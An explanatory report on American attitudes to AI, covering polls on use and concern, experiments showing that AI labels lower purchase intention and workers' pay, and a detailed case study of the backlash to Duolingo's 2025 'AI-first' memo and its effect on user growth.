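Most Americans who have used AI tools are also concerned about AI. Quinnipiac University found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI, while only 27% said they had never used AI tools. Even if every non-user was concerned, at least 53% of adults had used AI and were concerned about it, which is nearly three-quarters of everyone who had used it. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* reports a May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults in which 73% used AI at least monthly and 62% opposed building more data centres, so at least 35% did both.

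Frequent users of AI view it much more favourably than people who rarely or never use it. Everything-PR's *Does Daily AI Use Predict Views of AI?* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,228 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Among daily users, favourable views of AI outnumbered unfavourable ones by 57 points, so at most about a fifth of them viewed it unfavourably. Among people who rarely or never used it, unfavourable views led by 42 points. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* also found that people who use AI daily or weekly view it far more favourably than those who don't.

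The most frequent users therefore mostly like AI, and many of the critics who use it probably use it only occasionally. But people can like AI and still fear it. Makridis found more fear of job loss among frequent users than among occasional ones.

### Useful to me, bad for everyone

Part of the gap may come from people who use AI at work while disliking what it does to society. Among chatbot users with a job, 63% use one for work tasks. But work alone can't explain the gap, because 86% of all users search for information with chatbots and 51% use them for fun.

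Americans are less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. In February 2026, 40% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. For the impact on themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%.

The difference is larger when people judge their own chatbot use. Of chatbot users, 61% told Pew that chatbots helped their productivity and 9% that they hurt it. For creativity, 43% said chatbots helped and 22% said they hurt, even though most Americans had expected AI to make people in general less creative. Most users (72%) said chatbots made no difference to their relationships, while half of all adults had expected AI to weaken people's relationships. These comparisons are rough because they compare users in 2026 with all adults in 2025, and users may rate a tool they chose more favorably. Users may also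 misjudge the effects on themselves, for example by not noticing that their essays have become duller since they began using a chatbot.

The difference between AI's usefulness to a person and its effect on society explains much of why people can use AI and still disapprove of it. A student, for example, can find a chatbot handy for revision and think that schools would be better off without it. This difference doesn't explain everything, because more people expect AI to be bad for them personally than good.

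### Does using AI make people worry?

Concern about AI has risen fastest among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots. They are also less sure than older people that chatbots help them. A quarter of all adults under 30 say chatbots help their creativity and 20% say chatbots hurt it, according to the Pew Research Center (2026) report on the February survey.

But concern has not risen everywhere that chatbot use has, as we would expect if use caused worry. Chatbot use has grown in every age group since 2024, steeply among people in their 30s and 40s. Between 2024 and 2026, concern rose by 16 points among under-30s but by only 4 among those aged 30 to 49, and it fell by 9 among those aged 50 to 64. Young people's opinions have also worsened without much extra use. In a Gallup survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, described by Higher Ed Dive, weekly use rose by only four points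 in a year, to 51%, while the share who thought AI tools could help them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%.

Americans who say they know more about AI tend to be both more concerned and more excited about it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned and 44% were very or somewhat excited. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 31% and 12%.

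A survey that follows the same people over time could show whether they become more worried after they start using AI, which polls that question different people each time can't do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has run one such survey, interviewing 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. For now, the idea that using AI makes people more worried is plausible for some young adults but a weak explanation for everyone else.

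### Do people feel they have a choice?

Judging by how many people want more control, some seem to use AI without having chosen it. This is plausible for AI built into other products, such as the unwanted features in Windows. Search engines also show AI summaries at the top of results whether or not people ask for them. In the US, 60% of adults say they read these summaries, and another 10% aren't sure whether they do.

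Half of adults still don't use chatbots, which makes it harder to believe that people feel pressured to use them. Of those non-users, 67% say they are unlikely to start in the next 12 months, and 60% give lack of interest as a major reason. Pressure is more likely at work, where colleagues or competitors may already use AI, as Bangladeshi freelancers told Hasan.

Of the chatbot users Pew surveyed, 36% enjoy using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, 38% somewhat, and 25% not too much or not at all. Some of that last group may feel they have to use chatbots, while others may just find them useful but dull. Pew asked non-users why they stay away, but it didn't ask users whether they felt obliged to start, so the enjoyment figures are only indirect evidence of obligation.

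### What usage tells a company

A company that treats usage as approval will overestimate how much its customers like AI, especially if the feature is on by default. Even people who choose to use AI may not trust it. In March 2026, 51% of Americans had used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

Usage is also a poor measure of how people feel about the company itself. Gallup found that the share of people under 30 who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Young customers of a subscription app could use its AI features more and still become more willing to believe the worst about the company's motives.

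Better evidence would come from seeing what people do when they can easily decline an AI feature. If a company turns a feature off by default and many people switch it on and keep it on, they probably want it. If use falls sharply, the earlier usage figures mostly reflected the default, though some people may not have known the feature existed. A short survey could help distinguish these explanations, especially if it asks people separately whether the feature helps them and whether they think it is good for society.

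In 2025, 73% of Americans were willing to let AI help with their daily activities at least a little, though only 13% would let it help a lot. Companies would therefore be wrong to assume that every worried customer is about to leave.

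## Experiments on how people react to AI in products and work

Polls show that many people dislike what AI may do, but not whether this changes what they buy. Experiments give better evidence of that. Researchers show everyone the same product, story or worker, tell only some people that AI was involved, and compare the responses. People usually give lower ratings when told that AI was involved. The results are mixed when real money is at stake. Readers offered as much money to finish a story they thought AI had written as one they thought a person had written, but people paid gig workers less when the workers used AI.

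### Adding "AI" to a product description

Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published the best-known of these experiments in 2024. They surveyed more than 1,000 US adults about eight categories of products and services. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the term "artificial intelligence". People who read that version said they were less likely to buy it. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* reports the same result in all eight categories. The drop was larger for purchases that tend to make people anxious, such as medical devices and financial services.

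These experiments measure purchase intention, a participant's rating of how likely they would be to buy a product, usually with no money at stake. The researchers think purchase intention fell because mentioning AI lowers emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel relying on something. That is plausible but hard to prove with a questionnaire, because someone who dislikes a television for another reason may also say they trust it less.

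The comparison may also exaggerate the effect. According to Rogelberg's *‘Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?’* (2024), Gursoy said the team compared products described as "AI-powered" with products described as "high tech". If so, part of the gap may come from "high tech" attracting buyers rather than from "AI" putting them off. The result would still help a marketer choose between the two phrases, but it wouldn't show that mentioning AI is worse than using neither phrase.

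Gursoy offered two explanations for the result. One was that AI threatens people's sense of who they are, a fear he connected with young people's worry about losing their jobs. The other was that many shoppers don't see why a coffee maker or vacuum cleaner needs AI.

### Goods designed by AI

Later experiments have focused more on products that AI helped to design. Zhen Yang and Allen Ding Tian ran nine online experiments with participants from China and the US, using physical goods such as perfume and snacks. According to Science Says' *‘AI-designed’ hurts sales*, purchase intention was up to 28.8% lower when goods were labelled as designed by AI rather than by people.

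The 28.8% drop is the largest in the nine experiments. Yang and Tian also described some products as the joint work of a person and AI, for example by saying that a designer had used AI to brainstorm colour combinations. Purchase intention for these was 3.5% higher than for products designed by people alone and 12.8% higher than for products designed by AI alone. If both figures come from the same experiment, purchase intention there was only about 8% lower for AI-designed products than for human-designed ones.

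Yang and Tian think people prefer to buy from designers they can identify with, and that people don't identify with machines. Consistent with this, the penalty for AI-designed goods was larger among people who tie their identity to a product, as some motorcyclists do with their Harleys. The penalty also reversed when people imagined renting. They were 14% more willing to rent AI-designed goods, such as camping gear, than human-designed ones. A wish to protect designers' jobs would not easily explain the rental result, since a designer loses the same work whether customers rent or buy.

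Other researchers have found similar penalties, with exceptions. In *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs* (2026), Kim, Shin and Shin report that tourists found AI-designed souvenirs less authentic and so were less keen to buy them. Signs that someone had verified the product, or that time to buy it was short, weakened this effect. *AI vs human design in fashion* (2025) found that people preferred clothes by human designers, except when the clothes were highly innovative.

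Combining people and AI usually does better than using AI alone. Four studies in *How Does Human‐AI Co‐Creation Design Help Luxury Brands Win Consumers' Favor?* found this for luxury goods, and the researchers attribute it to perceived effort. People thought more effort had gone into a joint design than an AI-only one, and more still if the human had led the work.

A study of packaging, described in Labels & Labeling's *Hybrid AI design wins consumer preference*, also compared joint designs with purely human ones:

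| Measure | AI concept refined by a person | Person only | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall appeal, out of 7 | 5.36 | 4.85 | 4.42 |
| Willingness to pay, relative to the usual price | +6.9% | +2.4% | −1.8% |
| Chosen as the pack people would most likely buy | 42% | 39% | 17% |

People found the joint designs clearly more appealing, but chose them only slightly more often when they had to pick one pack. The packs themselves differed, so the experiment tested design quality as much as attitudes to AI, and the joint designs may have looked better.

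Science Says recommends that companies name the designer who used the AI. This may reassure buyers, but the label "our designer used AI" would be accurate even if two other designers had lost their jobs because one designer with AI could do the work of three.

### Layoffs and the work left to people

Consumers dislike mass layoffs, and they react worse when a company moves jobs abroad than when it cuts them for other reasons, such as automation. Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Collective Layoffs and Offshoring*, after running nine experiments with 5,568 participants and analysing 29,045 responses to layoffs in a large online community and 1,261 layoff announcements in the European Union.

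The researchers explain this with a "social contract", an unwritten expectation that firms will support members of their own society. Offshoring seems an especially bad breach because the company still needs workers but hires them abroad. As this explanation predicts, offshoring drew a stronger reaction when the dismissed workers lived in the consumer's own country, when the firm was domestic, and when most of its customers were domestic.

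People can be less angry about automation than about offshoring and still be angry, so Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, goes further than the evidence when it concludes that people see automating a plant as inevitable or at least excusable. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told the magazine that any collective layoff is "clearly a violation" of the social contract. A firm that replaces staff with AI can therefore expect less anger than if it moved the jobs abroad, but probably more than if it kept the staff.

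Even this may be too reassuring now, because the research appeared at the start of 2025 and the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce jobs has grown since then. "Automation" can also mean a robot arm in a car factory, which may bother people less than a program that writes or draws. The social contract explanation also suggests that customers care about which workers a company replaces. If an American bank replaced a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, few Americans might complain about the lost jobs, though many could complain about the chatbot itself.

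Some evidence suggests that layoffs hurt sales. *The Commercial Consequences of Collective Layoffs* (Landsman and Stremersch, 2020) examined 205 layoff announcements in the car industry. After an announcement, the company sold fewer cars, its advertising did less to raise sales and its customers became more sensitive to price. Carmakers often cut staff because they expect weaker demand, so the layoffs may not have caused the whole drop. The announcements also predate generative AI, so the study doesn't show how customers would respond to layoffs blamed on AI.

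People also care about what work the remaining staff do. *Robots with hearts*, by Bhoumik, Fang and Igarashi, reports four experiments set in shops and other services that varied how a brand divided tasks between AI and its employees. Participants thought worse of the brand, and found it less ethical, when AI did the empathetic tasks, such as comforting customers, and employees did the mechanical ones, such as scanning items. The effect was stronger for small brands. So keeping everyone employed may not be enough to satisfy customers. They may feel sorry for staff left with the dull work, or just want a person to talk to when something goes wrong.

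Some experiments on AI and jobs measure political attitudes rather than buying. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) reports two experiments on nationally representative samples, one of 1,202 people in the UK and one of 1,200 in the US. Some participants read that AI replaces human work, and others read that it creates work. Those who read that it replaces work reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

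This experiment compared a gloomy message with a hopeful one, so it doesn't show how much the gloomy one lowered trust and how much the hopeful one raised it. It also doesn't show that people who fear for jobs will avoid AI products, since they might buy the same things as before and blame the government. According to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the researchers didn't test why the messages had this effect.

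### Pay for workers who use AI

Experiments also show that AI can lower what people are willing to pay workers, even those who keep their jobs. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found across 13 studies with 4,956 participants that people consistently paid less to workers who used AI.

An earlier version, *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), describes the designs in detail. In the first study, 303 people imagined running a small business that had paid graphic designers between $40 and $60 for about an hour's work. A new designer agreed to make an advertisement and estimated it would take about an hour. Half of the participants also read that they had agreed to the designer's request to use AI. They offered $33 on average, compared with $47 from the other participants.

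That is a cut of 30% for the same estimated hour. It equals 1.23 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The later studies varied the worker's position:

| Participants | Worker | Type of payment | With AI | AI not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 303 | New designer | Fee | $33 | $47 |
| 359 | New designer, reworded scenario | Fee | $35 | $47 |
| 395 | Freelancer | Bonus | $15 | $27 |
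| 395 | Salaried designer | Bonus | $16 | $31 |
| 200 | Designer with no history with the client | Fee | $36 | $48 |
| 200 | Designer with four years' history with the client | Fee | $40 | $53 |

Loyalty raised the fee but didn't shrink the penalty for using AI, and a salaried designer lost at least as much of the bonus as a freelancer did. These payments were imaginary, but in two further studies participants paid real money to real gig workers and again paid less to those who used AI.

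The researchers first attributed the penalty to people thinking that workers who used AI deserved less credit. In the 2026 version, they attribute it to how much effort people think the worker made and to perceived agency, which is how far people see the worker as the source of the main creative or intellectual contribution. The explanations overlap, since people usually give more credit to someone who worked hard and had the idea. Workers who kept control of the creative core of a task recovered most of the lost pay. Contracts that forbid pay cuts also reduced the penalty, but freelancers like those Hasan interviewed in Bangladesh rarely have that protection.

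People will spend their own money to penalise AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first had people count emojis in grids for a bonus of up to £1. Some could press a button to see a correct answer from AI. Then 491 other people in the UK each received 40 pence, which they could keep or use to destroy part of the bonus of someone who had counted emojis. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence of the bonus, and they gained nothing from it.

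On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of counters who had used AI for all five grids, and less if the counter had used it for fewer. This figure makes them sound harsher than they were, because destroying 36 pence cost them about seven pence, only one of each participant's 13 decisions counted, and some people in such games destroy money for no apparent reason. The task matters too, because counting frogs among broccoli takes nothing but effort, so a person who lets AI do it has contributed almost nothing.

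People may mark AI users down for reasons besides dislike. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers ranked 20 others after seeing how accurate each had been on an earlier job and how much each had relied on AI. The workers earned more if their rankings matched the number of correct answers those people gave on the next job. They still ranked heavy AI users lower, even though evaluators had recently judged the workers on their own AI use. They may have done so partly because they believed that people who rely on AI are less able.

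Studies of earnings outside the laboratory have found both losses and gains. Kim and colleagues cite research in which freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, earned 5.2% less a month in fields that generative AI affected, and in which translators' freelance earnings fell by 30% after ChatGPT came out. They also cite studies in which exposure to AI was linked to higher wages in Germany, and job advertisements in India offered higher pay for AI skills. Freelancers may have lost some of this income because clients think less of AI-assisted work, but the losses could also come from cheaper competition and from clients using AI to do the work themselves.

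Customers might apply the same reasoning to companies that sell to the public. Someone who pays a designer less for using AI might also expect a cheaper subscription once an app replaces its writers with AI. This is still a guess, because Kim and colleagues tested pay for workers, not prices for products.

### False claims about using AI

In the emoji experiment, counters who reported using no AI lost more money than those the researchers had observed using none, apparently because people suspected them of lying. A company that promises to avoid AI may face the same suspicion, and a further risk if the promise turns out to be false.

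Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, tested how customers react when they discover that a company lied about whether it uses AI. Their 401 US participants read about a fictitious health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In the story, the customer later fell ill, got less cover than expected and learned whether the insurer had in fact used AI to calculate the cover. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to renew, how favourably they saw the company and how betrayed they felt.

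| What the insurer did | What it had claimed | Likely to renew | Favourable view | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | To use AI | 2.04 | 2.49 | 5.06 |
| Used AI | Not to use AI | 1.95 | 2.12 | 5.51 |
| Did not use AI | To use AI | 2.22 | 2.44 | 5.20 |
| Did not use AI | Not to use AI | 3.06 | 3.39 | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare honest and lying insurers that made the same claim about AI. Among insurers that claimed to avoid AI, the one that lied scored 1.95 for renewal and the honest one scored 3.06, a gap of 0.78 standard deviations. Among those that claimed to use AI, the one that lied scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that falsely denying AI use does serious damage and that falsely claiming to use AI does no damage.

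For a company that has already settled whether it uses AI, the relevant comparison is between telling the truth about it and lying. An insurer that uses AI scores 2.04 if it admits this and 1.95 if customers catch it denying it. The lie makes people feel more betrayed but barely changes how many would renew. An insurer that doesn't use AI scores 3.06 if it says so and 2.22 if it falsely claims to use it. Falsely claiming to use AI therefore lowers the score more than falsely denying it. Only the insurer that avoided AI and had said so did clearly better than the rest.

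The scenario probably favours that insurer, because a sick customer with a disappointing payout is looking for someone to blame and can easily blame a calculation by AI. Customers of a clothing brand might care much less. Every participant also learned the truth, so the experiment can't show whether a false denial helps a company when nobody finds out.

### When the purchase is real

Participants asked about purchase intention can reject an AI-designed chair without consequence, but a shopper who rejects one has to find another. The most direct test of this difference is Abel and Johnson's *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), which gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had written in the style of the acclaimed author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had.

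The story stopped in the middle, and participants stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A randomly drawn price then decided whether each person paid and read on. Under this method, people do best by stating what the ending is worth to them, because they may miss an ending they wanted if they name too little and may overpay if they name too much.

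Participants who thought AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations worse and found it less authentic and more predictable. But they offered to pay only 0.2 cents less on average, a difference of about 1%, and the typing time they offered differed by about 2%. The experiment could have missed a small effect on the amount people would pay, but an effect above 0.18 standard deviations is unlikely.

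Afterwards, 37% said they would pay more for human writing. Of these, 64% (nearly a quarter of all participants) gave human writers' livelihoods as a reason. But even among those who said they valued human writing more, participants who read the "AI" story offered about as much as those who read the "human" one.

This is strong evidence that a stated preference for human work can vanish when it costs something, but only for a purchase worth a few cents. The participants were also halfway through a story and may have wanted to know how it ended. Some might never have started a novel with an AI label on its cover. They also decided in private, whereas some people buy human-made things partly so that others will notice.

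Abel and Johnson's findings on readers are consistent with Kim and colleagues' findings on employers, because people seem most willing to act on a dislike of AI when they lose little by doing so. An employer saves money by paying an AI user less, while a reader who rejects an AI story misses the ending.

AI is also harder to overlook in an experiment than in a shop. Abel and Johnson, for example, showed the AI group a picture of a robot typing on a laptop. A shopper may never read the small print that discloses AI, or may read it while thinking about the price, the brand and the queue.

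Most of these experiments also keep price the same, although saving money is a main reason companies use AI. In the packaging study, people would pay about four percentage points more for a human design than for an AI-only one, so a discount of around 5% would roughly make up the difference. Whether using AI saves enough to cover that discount depends on the product, since package design is a tiny part of the cost of a box of cereal, while a translator's time is most of the cost of a translation.

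Abel and Johnson cite a study in which people rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, but gave higher ratings to poems that AI had actually written. A company that uses AI well might therefore gain more from a better product than it loses from the label, but if it uses AI badly, it could lose on both.

Researchers used AI to analyse hundreds of losing entries from a design contest and turn them into new written suggestions. Designers at the fashion house Missoni based six designs on these, and the AI picked two to sell. Wisconsin School of Business' *Unlocking Hidden Value* (2025) reports that the two outsold the contest winners by more than two to one in Missoni's shops and online. In separate experiments, however, telling people that AI had helped with the design lowered what they would pay. Two designs from one brand are too few to show that AI generally improves sales, but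 the results give companies a reason to use AI without disclosing it.

The largest field experiments test AI that helps sell things. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports randomised experiments on millions of users and products at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. The retailer added generative AI to seven parts of its business, including customer service, advertising and the matching of shoppers with products. The gains were larger among less experienced shoppers, who probably need more help finding what they want. These experiments measure how AI changes a service, not how people react to the word "AI", since a shopper can benefit from a better product match without knowing that AI made it.

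Evidence on labels in a real market comes mainly from Steam, an online shop for computer games that requires developers to disclose generative AI. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic found in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) that negative reviews of games with a disclosure contain more criticism of AI. But in a sample of such games from 2024 and 2025, the median share of positive reviews was 85.9%, according to *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026). Neither result shows how many sales were lost because of the label, since players who saw it and decided not to buy are unlikely to have left a review.

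## Duolingo's AI-first memo

In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, co-founder and chief executive of Duolingo, announced that AI would take over work from the company's contractors, and many users threatened to leave. Duolingo then changed its message, its social media posts and eventually one rule for its staff. But it kept using AI to make courses, and made far more of them. The protest probably slowed its growth that spring. Judging by the company's forecast, the shortfall was at most about 1.7 million daily users out of nearly 48 million, and may have been much smaller.

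### The memo and the protest

Von Ahn emailed the memo to all employees and posted it on LinkedIn on 28 April. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, reproduced its main rules. Duolingo would "gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle". A team would get new staff only if it could not automate more of its work, and AI use would count in both hiring and performance reviews. Von Ahn also cited customers' need for content, and he thought that producing enough of it without AI would take decades. Duolingo had recently replaced a slow, manual way of writing courses with one that relied on AI.

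Many of the replies were furious. Braun (2025), in *Duolingo’s CEO outlined his plan to become an ‘AI-first’ company*, quotes one person who promised to cancel a subscription, another who wrote "AI first means people last", and a third who refused to support a company that replaced humans with AI. Munis (2026), in *‘I’m not going to force you’*, reports that long-time users also said they were deleting the app. Those who stopped practising lost their streak, the app's count of consecutive days, which some people keep going for years.

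The comments Braun quotes are about job displacement, mostly of other people. Few of the critics can have worked for Duolingo, so their worry was largely societal. But some paying users complained about the quality of the lessons. Osmonbekov (2026), in *How Duolingo’s reaction to artificial intelligence illustrates the technology’s double-edged potential*, quotes one who said that the content had become "AI slop".

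### What von Ahn took back

*Luis von Ahn on LinkedIn* (Willison, 2025) quotes a clarification that von Ahn posted in May. He wrote that he did not see AI as replacing what Duolingo's employees do, and that the company was still hiring at the same speed. He also promised workshops and time to experiment with AI. Willison thought that this "really isn't saying very much". He couldn't tell whether the protest, which was especially strong on TikTok, threatened the business or came from a loud minority.

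Von Ahn told the Financial Times that he hadn't expected so much anger, and that other technology companies were doing similar things but Duolingo had been open about it. His comparison had some basis, since the payments company Klarna had also announced its AI in terms of the staff it replaced.

In August he told the New York Times that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee and did not plan to, and he blamed himself for giving too little context in the memo. Coacci (2025), in *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’*, also reports him saying that the number of contractors had always gone up and down with the company's needs.

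Both clarifications are consistent with the April memo, in which von Ahn said that contractors would lose work but did not threaten to dismiss employees. A promise about full-time staff mainly reassures the people whose jobs were least at risk. Coacci cites an MIT report which found that AI was mainly displacing outsourced work, not domestic full-time jobs. Neither clarification told contractors, such as freelance writers of Spanish exercises, whether their work would last. Without figures for contractors, outsiders can't tell how much paid work the policy removed.

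### The rule for staff

By April 2026 Duolingo had stopped judging employees on their use of AI. Von Ahn said on a podcast that some had begun to ask whether the company wanted them to use AI just for the sake of using it. He now wanted people to do their jobs as well as possible, with AI where it helped. He added that AI-written code could be hard to debug and that AI was not consistently reliable at writing stories for the app.

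These complaints came from staff and were about whether the tool works. Munis cites a global survey in which more than a third of employees had skipped AI on some tasks because it would have interrupted or slowed their work, so Duolingo's employees were not unusual. The change also came almost a year after the protest. Nothing von Ahn said suggests that public anger was the reason for dropping the rule, though it may have made the rule easier to drop.

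His account seems to conflict with his insistence in August 2025 that the memo had not drawn scrutiny from staff. Both statements could be true if employees objected only after managers began applying the rule.

### AI courses and features continued

Duolingo published 20,500 course units (collections of lessons) in the first three months of 2026. The quarterly figure was 7,100 in 2025 and 1,800 in 2024, according to Duolingo's *shareholder letter Q1 2026* (2026). The company credits AI tools for the increase.

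Duolingo's headcount also rose by about 10% in a year, according to *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026). That supports von Ahn's promise to full-time staff, though it doesn't show what happened to contractors. The number of new units doesn't measure lost jobs either, because Duolingo would probably never have paid people to write 20,500 units a quarter. Critics feared that AI would displace the smaller amount of work that people were already doing.

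Duolingo also gave more customers an AI feature called Video Call, in which learners practise conversation with an animated character. It had reserved the feature for Max, its most expensive subscription, because each call cost about 30 cents to run. Cheaper models cut that to less than one cent, von Ahn says in The Motley Fool's *Duolingo (DUOL) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Duolingo then began moving Video Call to the cheaper Super subscription, which has about ten times as many users. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the company announced the end of Max in November 2026. By then the technology was cheap enough to offer more widely, though someone who saw only that Duolingo had scrapped its AI subscription might mistake the decision for a retreat under pressure.

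### How many users the protest cost

The best evidence that the backlash hurt Duolingo's business comes from von Ahn. Duolingo's social media accounts had long attracted users with provocative jokes, which he calls "unhinged" posts. On the August 2025 call about second-quarter results, he said that daily active users (the average number of people who use the app on a given day) had grown 40%, the low end of an expected 40–45%. He said growth was at the low end because the company had stopped posting "edgy" content after the backlash.

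The chief executive's statement to investors that his own memo hurt growth is persuasive because he had little to gain from making it. Duolingo's *shareholder letter Q2 2025* (2025), released the same day, does not mention the protest and describes 40% growth as "in line with our expectations". Both descriptions are accurate, since 40% was inside the range.

Duolingo had 34.1 million daily users in the second quarter of 2024, so each percentage point of growth represents 341,000 people. Growth of 40% brought the total to 47.7 million. The table shows how many daily users the company would have had with faster growth, and roughly how much the additional users would have added to bookings, the value of everything customers bought in the quarter. Bookings were $268 million, or about $5.60 for each of the 47.7 million daily users.

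| Growth without the backlash | Daily users | Shortfall | Shortfall as a share of actual users | Bookings lost in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 48.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.7% | $2 million |
| 42.5% | 48.6 million | 0.9 million | 1.8% | $5 million |
| 45% | 49.4 million | 1.7 million | 3.6% | $10 million |

The last column probably overstates the immediate loss, because it assumes that the missing users would have spent as much as everyone else, and new users often take a long time to start paying. Duolingo's total bookings beat the company's expectations that quarter. The estimate also depends on the forecast, and the loss would be zero if growth was going to be 40% even without the protest.

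The shortfall of 1.7 million in the daily average may include people who practised less often as well as people who quit. Von Ahn attributes it mainly to people who never joined because they never saw a viral post. If he is right, much of the shortfall came from how Duolingo responded to the anger. Continuing the jokes might have made the shortfall smaller, or it might have given critics more places to complain.

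Duolingo's paying subscribers rose from 10.3 million at the end of March 2025 to 10.9 million at the end of June, so the threats to cancel led to no visible wave of cancellations. But most of its subscriptions last twelve months, so someone who turned off automatic renewal in May 2025 could have remained in the count until the following spring.

Subscriber growth slowed from 37% in June 2025 to 17% a year later. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026) put the total at 12.7 million subscribers by then. Some angry customers may have chosen not to renew. However, Duolingo had decided to push free users less hard to pay, which would also slow subscriber growth.

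### Growth recovered in 2026

Growth in daily users kept slowing until early 2026 and then picked up. The last column shows how many more people used the app each day than a year earlier.

| Quarter | Daily users | Growth in a year | Users added in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 46.6 million | 49% | About 15 million |
| Second, 2025 | 47.7 million | 40% | 13.6 million |
| Third, 2025 | Just over 50 million | 36% | About 13 million |
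| Fourth, 2025 | 52.7 million | 30% | 12.2 million |
| First, 2026 | 56.5 million | 21% | 9.9 million |
| Second, 2026 | 58.7 million | 23% | 11.0 million |
| Third, 2026 | 64.9 million | 29% | About 15 million |

On Duolingo's November call, von Ahn said the pause in provocative posts was still hurting growth in the third quarter of 2025 (Duolingo, 2025). The company had resumed the posts only in the previous few weeks, and they had not regained their full reach.

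He also said growth had been about 30% in both September and October. If growth for the whole quarter was 36%, July and August must have averaged about 39%, hardly less than in the spring. The sharp drop therefore came more than four months after the memo. The pause in posts could have had a delayed effect, but people who left over the memo would presumably have left sooner.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

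Much of the slowdown in Duolingo's user growth came from its larger user base. Daily users rose by 13.6 million, or 40%, in the year to the second quarter of 2025. Adding another 13.6 million over the next year would have meant growth of only about 29%. Actual growth was 23%. By this estimate, size accounts for about two-thirds of the fall from 40%. That share may be too high, since an app that spreads by word of mouth might add more people each year as it grows.

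Strong earlier growth also made Duolingo's later growth look worse. Daily users had grown by 59% in the second quarter of 2024. In early 2025, Duolingo attracted many people with its "Dead Duo" campaign, in which it pretended that its owl mascot had died, so the first quarter of 2026 was compared with a particularly strong quarter a year earlier.

The dead-owl campaign also makes the spring 2025 figures harder to interpret. Duolingo gained only 1.1 million daily users between the first and second quarters of that year, compared with about 2.8 million in the same period of 2024 and 2.2 million in 2026. The difference of 1.1 to 1.7 million is close to the upper estimate of how many users Duolingo lost to the protest. But some of the people who joined because of the dead owl would have left by spring anyway. A June campaign also raised the 2026 figure by letting people recover a lost streak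 if they completed three lessons, which more than 15 million did.

Duolingo's size and earlier growth can explain why its growth slowed over a year. They are a poor explanation for a result at the bottom of the expected range, because the company knew both when it made its forecast. The protest is a better explanation for that small disappointment than for the long slowdown that followed.

The company's preferred explanation for the slowdown is its **efforts to make money**. In Duolingo's *shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* (2026), von Ahn attributes the slowdown partly to size and partly to "friction", such as extra adverts and prompts to subscribe. He planned to give up more than $50 million of bookings in 2026 to make the free version more pleasant. By comparison, the highest estimate of the protest's cost is $10 million a quarter, or about $40 million if it lasted a whole year.

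Duolingo forecast user growth of about 20% for 2026 and exceeded that, which fits the friction explanation. But it also spent more on marketing and ran promotions with two mobile games, Brawl Stars and Eggy Party, so the recovery doesn't prove that friction was the problem. Its explanations also warrant caution because the company has an interest in blaming something it can fix, and shareholders are suing it over what it told them about user growth.

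Competition from chatbots is a plausible cause, since ChatGPT can hold a conversation in more than 50 languages and correct a learner's grammar. The Next Web's *Duolingo beat every estimate Wall Street had* (2026) presents this as the main threat to the company. Osmonbekov notes that a $20 chatbot subscription costs less than Duolingo's $30 Max plan did.

Competition from chatbots is so far a weak explanation for Duolingo's slowdown in user growth. Retention reached a record 84% in the second quarter of 2026, whereas it would probably have fallen if chatbots were taking many of Duolingo's learners. The company also reported that its intake of new users was growing faster in almost every region, which suggests that chatbots weren't discouraging many people from signing up.

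It may better explain why the share price had fallen by about 80% from its peak by April 2026. The shares reached their record high of $540 in May 2025, after the memo and during the protest, which is hard to reconcile with Osmonbekov's claim that the memo contributed to a dip in the shares.

### Did Duolingo lose young Americans?

One could argue that the protest hardly mattered. Subscribers and bookings grew strongly in the quarter when people were most angry. By late 2026 Duolingo was adding about as many users a year as before the memo, even though it was using more AI than ever. Many critics may have kept using the app, which would fit the gap between use and approval that polls find.

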